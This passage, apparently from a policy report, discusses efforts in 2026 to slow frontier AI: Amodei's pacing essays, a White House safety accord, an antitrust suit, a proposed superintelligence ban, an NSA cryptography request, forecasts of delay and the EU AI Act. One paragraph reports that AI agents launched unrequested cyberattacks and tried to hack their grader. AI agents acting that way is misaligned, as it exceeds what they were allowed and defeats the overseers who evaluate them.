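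The signatories, who had inside knowledge of frontier AI, reasoned that companies might be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people could understand or control it. They thought society might then need to slow AI development to gain time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that no tools existed to enforce a slowdown on everyone, including rivals.

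The statement asked for so little that people could sign it without agreeing on whether to slow down yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI wanted companies to coordinate now to slow what he called a deadly race. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed, and he hoped companies would start designing that coordination before the government became involved. If the race is a stag hunt, such common knowledge could help companies trust one another to slow down. But employees signed as individuals, so their signatures did not bind their employers.

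### The September calls

The idea drew far more attention in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might soon kill everyone. On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for a slowdown. He wrote that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

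Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators, which it could do without anyone else's consent. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk responded favourably to their rival's essay, but doing so committed them to very little.

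President Trump opposed the calls. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI, wins". The Chinese government also dismissed the calls, describing them as fearmongering from a Cold War playbook. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would pose a grave danger to the world, so Chinese officials may have been objecting to that claim more than to the idea of a mutual limit. In the same month, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, which Amodei later praised. The hotline would not limit AI development, but it would give the two governments some practice in sharing bad news.

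The White House's main response was an accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29. The single-page document calls for four levels of checks, including evaluators from outside the company and independent supervision by its board (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility. Although the government had authority over all six companies, it asked them to police themselves and did not ask them to slow down.

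Some critics objected to who was making the proposals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but denied that the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Critics had raised similar doubts when Anthropic called for a pause earlier. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* noted that the call came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Self-interest is a good reason to check a proposal's details. A limit that kept every company in its current position would benefit Anthropic, but one that held back only the most capable models would help its rivals catch up.

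### A lawsuit and a proposed ban

Amodei had warned that some useful coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Six days after his essay appeared, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

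Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, though Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. In November, most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Each company can set its own pace, but they may break the law if they set one together. Even if the suit fails, it may make their lawyers more cautious about such talks.

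Congress can bind every American developer. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) argues that the bill would reach much further than its name suggests.

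The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress, and in early December Sanders again urged a pause and a ban in a Senate speech. Congress has the authority to act in this case, but not enough lawmakers want to use it, even though most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. An American ban also would not stop Chinese companies from continuing.

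### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's requests have become more ambitious. In June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he asked for mandatory testing that would go beyond an executive order by Trump. On November 30, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the frontier. The law would let the government block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

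The speed limit, the most concrete part, would require a company that trained a significantly better model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait. The company could keep using its older models in the meantime, so it would lose only the extra speed from the new one.

Suppose each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast as the previous one. During a 14-day wait, the company does work that would have taken about nine days with the new model, so it loses nearly five days. Over six generations of models, it loses about four weeks. With a 75-day wait, it loses 25 days per generation, or about five months in total.

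Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects with the AI Futures Project's much more detailed model and gets similar answers. The estimates are medians from wide ranges:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A legal wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 | About 2 months to a superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to TED-AI |
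| A wait of 14 days throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks to a superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks to TED-AI |
| A six-week delay to one pretraining run, with other research continuing | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The figures for the legal wait are generous because they apply it to every small improvement. In practice, a company could try to avoid the wait by arguing that its latest model was not significantly better than the one before.

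Lifland supports much of the plan but thinks it does too little about rivals. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

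Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, but the available measurements put its lead at only a few months. A delay of 3.5 to 5 months is longer than the three-month lead Raschka calculated for public models but shorter than the six or seven months Epoch AI found in cybersecurity. If the smaller figure is closer to the true lead, the delay alone could let China catch up, unless Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy.

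Other critics think the plan goes too far. In October, Sacks objected to a safety bill drafted by Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier system. He said it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His concern is reasonable for any fixed threshold, because smaller companies will cross it as computing power gets cheaper, but a higher threshold would miss efficient frontier models. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

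### Delays that did happen

A few companies have delayed releasing or training models without a law requiring it. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding weaknesses in software. In November, the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to hold itself to a higher standard (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

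Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei said the training delay would continue past January if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to areas such as alignment.

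These steps differ in how much they slow AI. Withholding a model from customers reduces the harm they could do with it, but the company can still use it for research. Postponing a training run has little effect if researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, because the later run can use them. That is probably why a six-week postponement becomes a delay of only two or three days in Lifland's model. Moving 100 skilled people to other work may slow Anthropic more than the postponement, but nobody has published an estimate. Outsiders also cannot easily check whether training would otherwise have begun in November.

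Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and offering to slow to 50. He wants the car to stop, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

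Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). Shareholders may think that caution is good for business, or that these steps will hardly slow the company.

### The NSA and code-breaking

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, came closer to stopping a line of AI research. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials also worried that China might steal the work.

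The NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any later research to a small team working closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On December 5, the two companies announced that they had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, though none that posed an immediate threat. They did not announce a pause, and VandeHei could not establish whether every company had complied in private.

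The NSA has since disputed accounts of the request, Barrett (2026) reported on December 8 in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The agency's statement that it isn't slowing AI could be true even if it did ask for a pause, because code-breaking is a tiny part of AI research.

If the reports are right, this attempt met more of the four conditions than any other. The government wanted something specific, only a few companies were involved, and the NSA had the expertise to judge their work. But the government appears to have asked rather than ordered, and it had no way to stop foreign researchers from finding the same weaknesses. A pause on code-breaking would also leave companies free to build models that are better at mathematics in general, and those models would probably be better at breaking codes too.

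VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He does not name the models or say how long the delays lasted. If he is right, the American government has already slowed AI in particular cases, though it publicly opposes doing so.

### The odds of a year's delay

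In December 2026, the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, published the most direct estimate so far of whether these efforts will matter. Macroscopic Ventures, which commissioned the estimate, asked how likely deliberate pacing was to delay TED-AI by at least one, six, 12 or 24 months. The forecasters considered both pacing imposed by the American government and deliberate pacing of every kind, including voluntary measures. They gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing of any kind would delay TED-AI by a year or more (Oscar, *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

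The forecasters disagreed most about long delays. They gave estimates from 17% to 80% for the chance that a delay to TED-AI from pacing would reach two years if it reached one. Applied to the pooled 19%, that range gives about a 3% to 15% chance of a two-year delay. Much of the disagreement came from different views on how quickly China would catch up if the United States slowed down alone, and how likely the two countries were to reach a deal.

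The forecasters also disagreed about whether the American government would impose even a one-month delay. Four put the chance at 25–30% and four at 55–70%. Those who gave lower odds tended to expect powerful AI sooner, which would leave less time to pass a law. A one-month delay from all causes combined seemed much easier to reach, and some forecasters thought existing voluntary measures might already have guaranteed it.

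The forecasters expected longer delays to need government action, because one or two companies can slow down much more easily than a whole industry can coordinate. They thought governments would be more likely to act after AI had caused a catastrophe. They also thought American states were more likely than the federal government to attempt pacing, but less able to cause a major delay. Federal pacing would need the support of either the president or two-thirds of both chambers of Congress. If Trump remained opposed and every member voted, it would need 67 senators and 290 representatives.

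The AI Futures Project's timelines assume no more pacing than in the recent past. Oscar added a delay to them, drawn at random from the panel's forecast, which made the median date for TED-AI seven to nine months later. He stresses that this is his own estimate, which the project has not endorsed.

The median delay in the panel's forecast is about four months, but a small chance of a very long delay raises the average to about eight. TED-AI's median arrival date moves by roughly the average delay because forecasters spread its possible arrival over many years. Even a fairly unlikely long delay shifts a lot of probability from before the old median date to after it.

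Oscar's calculation assumes pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI would otherwise come in 2027 or 2040, but he expects it to be more likely on longer timelines because governments would have more time to respond. If so, the earliest possible dates would move less than he calculated, and the latest ones more. He also suggests the panel may have underestimated how a short pause could give people time to organise a longer one.

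The panel had only eight people, and nobody has a track record on a question like this. Generalist forecasters have a poor recent record on AI's technical progress, but this question is largely political, which suits them better. A timeline should allow for an outcome with a one-in-five chance, without relying on it.

### Two ways to read the record

On one reading, almost four years of appeals have changed little. In 2023 campaigners asked all the laboratories to stop for six months. In 2026, with AI advancing faster than ever, one company offered to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. The main obstacles, competition between companies and distrust between the United States and China, were visible from the start. Support for slowing AI has spread from outside campaigners to the heads of the companies, but those companies are still competing to advance it.

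The other reading is that nobody has yet properly tested whether AI can be slowed. Only governments can bind all the companies in a country, and no government with power over frontier developers has openly tried to slow them. The United States aimed its export controls at a rival, asked its own companies to police themselves, and has not passed a ban or a legal limit on the pace of development. The failure of letters and essays is good evidence that voluntary appeals are too weak, but it is little evidence of what a binding law could do.

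The second reading is more accurate about what is possible, but the first may better predict the next few years, because governments still have reasons not to try to slow AI. Trump believes that slowing down would give China the lead, and Chinese officials have shown no public interest in a mutual limit. If VandeHei's account is right, though, American officials will slow particular models when they fear an immediate threat to national security, even while the president rejects a general slowdown.

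## How expectations about pace shape policy

When officials expect transformative AI to arrive affects which policies they choose, because every policy takes time to work and some may work too late. A government can issue an emergency order within weeks, but it needs years to staff a testing agency and decades to see the results of changing what schools teach.

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives the example of writing a new book, which takes about five years to have any real influence. He sees about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive sooner, so writing the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if AI were certain to come later. The table applies the same reasoning to policies, using forecasts from earlier sections. Each figure is the rough chance that the forecaster's milestone arrives after the policy has started to work.

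| Time the policy needs | Kokotajlo, early 2026 (TED-AI) | Ord (transformative AI) | LEAP experts, spring 2026 (AGI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 50% | 80% | over 85% |
| 10 years | 25% | 60% | 85% |
| 25 years | 10% | under 50% | 60% |

Kokotajlo's group has since moved its dates much earlier, so the figures in the first column are now too high to reflect his view. But even a low figure doesn't rule out a policy that works slowly. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next.

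### What each timeline favours

| Expected transformation | Policies this favours | If AI comes sooner | If AI comes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 5 years | Pacing, powers to block training or release | Even these may be too late | Delayed benefits, and powers that outlive their purpose |
| In 10 to 20 years | Testing agencies, trained inspectors, verified treaties | The inspectors are not ready | Some tests and rules go out of date |
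| In 30 to 50 years | Education, competition and labour policy | Nobody can stop a dangerous model | Little is lost, as most of these are useful anyway |

People who expect transformative AI soonest favour measures that governments and companies can take quickly. Slowing AI development also appeals to them because it would leave more time to prepare. If transformative AI is ten or twenty years away, governments can build institutions first and decide later how strictly to use them. If it is thirty to fifty years away, the main questions are who gains from AI and how workers adapt, which schools, courts and employers can influence gradually.

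One person can hold two of these positions. Someone who expects automated AI researchers in 2027 and a transformed economy in 2060 might want both emergency powers and better schools. Labour policy also depends on more than dates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about the economy mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to it, rather than when such AI would arrive. The experts strongly favoured targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

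Expecting powerful AI soon can also lead officials to try to speed up its development rather than slow it. If they think rivals will build it regardless, they have a reason to hurry.

### Hidden dates in official statements

Politicians seldom give a timeline for AI, but their arguments often depend on one. In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" (quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Waiting for the industry to mature before regulating it makes much more sense if AI will take decades to become dangerous than if it will take five years. President Trump has said that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence", without saying when the race would end (Pew Research Center 2026). OpenAI suggested a date in its March 2025 submission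 to the government, when it warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes how the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan recommended against regulating AI, on the grounds that regulation would impede American dominance. In May of that year, the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law but would have lasted until about 2035. In early 2026, Kokotajlo forecast about a 70% chance that TED-AI would arrive by then. The LEAP experts put the chance of AGI by the same date at no more than about 15%. To someone with Kokotajlo's timeline, the ban would have covered most of the period in which state rules could matter.

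Official positions can also change quickly. Trump began with a light-touch approach to AI regulation in order to beat China, but by May 2026 he was considering government oversight of new models, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act will have taken about seven years to go from proposal to full effect. The Act's dates in this table come mainly from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026. The release dates of ChatGPT and GPT-4 come from Humanist Perspectives (2023). The time horizons come from METR and are for a 50% success rate.

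| Date | The AI Act | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | ChatGPT does not exist |
| November 2022 to March 2023 | Legislators are still revising the proposal | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, then GPT-4, with a horizon of a few minutes |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final law | The first reasoning models are still to come |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | GPT-5 has a horizon of two to four hours |
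| June 2026 | The EU postpones the rules for high-risk systems | Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a horizon of about 12 hours |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | AI does 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision |
| December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses are due to apply | The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher by now |
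| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products are due to apply | |

The high-risk rules cover uses such as screening job applicants, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product. The first of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU delayed them by sixteen months. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). One reason for the delay was that Europe's standards bodies had not written the technical standards that would help companies comply. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard only in October 2026. Over sixteen months, a time horizon that doubles every 196 days grows almost sixfold, and one that doubles every 89 days grows more than fortyfold.

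This comparison makes the delay look worse than it is. A job applicant needs protection from an unfair automated rejection whether the software has a horizon of three minutes or three days, so better models don't make those rules obsolete. The chapter on general-purpose models is more sensitive to the pace of AI. Parliament and the Council later added it to the Commission's 2021 proposal, and it took effect quickly for a major law but slowly compared with the models' progress. It came into effect two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, and the EU could not fine the companies that make these models for another year.

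The delay also disappointed some people who thought the Act too strict. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU delayed the rules without fixing them.

### How beliefs affect the outcome

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the dangers of an AI race from the dangers of talking about one. They warned that developers might cut corners on safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration. If AI development is a stag hunt, where each party does best by cooperating but only if the others do too, talk of a race can help cause one by making each party doubt that the others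 will cooperate.

Ó hÉigeartaigh later helped trace how technology companies spread the race narrative in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Such talk has plausibly affected the pace of AI, but this is unproven because nobody has measured how much it has changed what the United States or China spends or builds.

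Abiri argues that sacrificing safety rules to win the race makes sense only if three things are true: extra speed produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down substantially, and being ahead makes a country safer overall. Abiri disputes the first, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Lawfare adds that rivals copy AI advances quickly, so racing ahead often speeds them up, and that the competition has no endpoint. But officials who believe that the first country to build superintelligence will win permanently could draw the opposite conclusion from a small gap, since every month would then matter more. The disagreement is mainly about how decisive coming first would be.

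The inevitability claim can discourage regulation more directly. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed fifteen hours of testimony from six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" because anyone could send AI software around the world. This was a fair point about published software, but Nvidia sells advanced chips, which are much easier to control. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," even though senators help decide whether it does.

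Leach points out that the industry seems to contradict itself when it describes AI as unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both could be true if rules stalled AI in one country while it advanced elsewhere. The industry's argument therefore needs evidence about what rivals would do, and calling AI "inevitable" can hide that need.

Fatalism can still lead to action. In Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Council on Foreign Relations, September 2026), a former Treasury official describes a "collective fatalism" among AI companies, which think someone will eventually invent whatever is possible. People who believe this may reject an indefinite pause but still want enough delay to prepare. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) describes other responses to the belief that AI's path is fixed. Some people who fear extinction want centralised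 control, people who want faster AI reject regulation, and some critics of the industry consider reform futile.

The assumption of choice can also cause delay because a minister who believes that society can stop AI whenever it wants has little reason to prepare now. Ord describes two related mistakes. One is to use uncertainty as an excuse to plan only for the date one prefers. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to end, which probably won't happen until AI is already changing the world. By then, as Collingridge warned, the easiest options may no longer exist. Public opinion could encourage such delay. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey with a 25% response rate, found that respondents thought transformative developments unlikely, and warned that this view might lead to too little investment in long-term safety.

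### Whether a nearer date changes minds

Campaigners often assume that people will demand action once they realise how soon AI may arrive. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested this in March 2024 with 2,440 American adults. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, with each group given a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060). A control group received no timeline. Everyone then said when they expected automation, how much they worried about it and which policies they supported.

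Messages giving shorter timelines for transformative AI did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or more money for retraining, according to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Taken together, the three messages tested raised concern about unemployment but did not change views on policy. Only the message giving 2060 as the date significantly increased worry about job loss by itself, perhaps because people found it more believable.

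The experiment could have missed a small effect. With about 610 people in each group and opinion evenly divided on a yes-or-no question, a gap of five percentage points between groups could easily be due to chance. The experiment also tested policies on jobs, not a slowdown in frontier development. People may be more willing to believe in a short timeline now than in early 2024, before the first reasoning models.

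Other experiments changed opinion by describing a harm or a benefit. In GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019, randomly chosen Americans read one of three messages about an arms race with China: a call to invest to stay ahead, a warning of catastrophic war, or the same warning with an appeal to common humanity. Only the plain warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The third message also described the danger, so mentioning a risk does not always change opinion either.

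In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who read about deceptive uses of AI in elections became significantly more likely to support completely stopping AI development and use. Even without that information, 39% of Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a complete stop. By contrast, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found in an experiment with 2,142 Americans that a positive message about AI's environmental impact lowered support for regulation.

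Public support for a ban also depends on the alternative. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, but only 21% preferred it to mandatory safety standards. The institute campaigns on AI policy, but the 42-point difference is still useful because both comparisons involved the same ban.

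The race argument may also be less persuasive to voters than to politicians. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that most voters, when made to choose in April 2026, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. None of these studies tested ministers or legislators, whose beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive affect policy more directly.

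### Policies that don't need a date

Some policies are useful whether transformative AI arrives in three years or thirty. For example, a rule can take effect when models reach a certain capability instead of in a certain year. People who expect that capability in 2027 can support the rule because it would protect them in time, as can people who expect it in 2060, because it would cost companies little before then.

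Such a rule must allow for the time it takes to apply. Suppose regulators want controls in place before any model reaches a 160-hour time horizon, and need six months to test a model, reach a decision and enforce it. The rule must then be triggered at about 84 hours if horizons double every 196 days, or about 38 hours if they double every 89 days. In May 2026, METR could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so regulators would also need better tests. Developers might try to keep their models just below the limit, or delay testing them.

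Governments could also build verification tools before deciding whether to use them, as the AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked. A way for inspectors to check a data centre without copying a company's secrets would be useful for a treaty in 2028 or 2045. The tools would not force anyone to slow down, so people could support them even if they disagree about pacing. But they would take years to develop, and chips that report their location could worry foreign buyers who fear American surveillance.

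A third approach is to prepare society for capabilities that will spread. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access to selected partners working on cyber defence. Open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity that October, so defenders may have about that long to fix weaknesses before attackers can download similar tools. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences before AI makes them easier to design. These measures still help if the inevitability claim is true, because they don't depend on stopping anyone from building better models. They would help much less against an AI system that had escaped human control.

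### The cost of acting too early

A government could be right to declare an emergency whenever the chance of transformative AI within five years reaches 20%, even though four out of five such emergencies would be false alarms. Ord compares ignoring a chance like that to a mayor hearing that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. Whether to evacuate depends on the burden it would impose. A measure that would halve the harm from a disaster with a 20% chance of happening is worthwhile if that harm would be more than ten times the burden of the measure. Emergency planning easily passes that test, but a long worldwide pause needs a much stronger case because it could delay new medicines for millions of people.

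False alarms also make later warnings less convincing. Ord expects some people to dismiss concerns about AI if 2027 passes without the events described in *AI 2027*. Officials can reduce this problem by giving a probability with any year they announce, though journalists may still report only the year.

A policy designed for a short timeline can be harmful on a longer one. American controls on chip exports may hold China back for a few years. But by 2035 China would have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry, and Ord warns that the controls might have helped it get ahead by then. The White House considered this risk when it drafted the controls, but was thinking about shorter timelines.

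Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that governments are giving attention and resources to a theoretical future system while labour protections and limits on surveillance fall behind. This is a serious objection to spending scarce legislative time on superintelligence alone, but a weaker one to outside testing or better cyber defences, which also reduce harm from present models.

Legislators can limit the harm from a false alarm by making emergency powers expire after a year or two unless they vote to renew them. Companies might then try to wait until the powers lapse, and a legislature tired of warnings might let the powers lapse just before they were needed.
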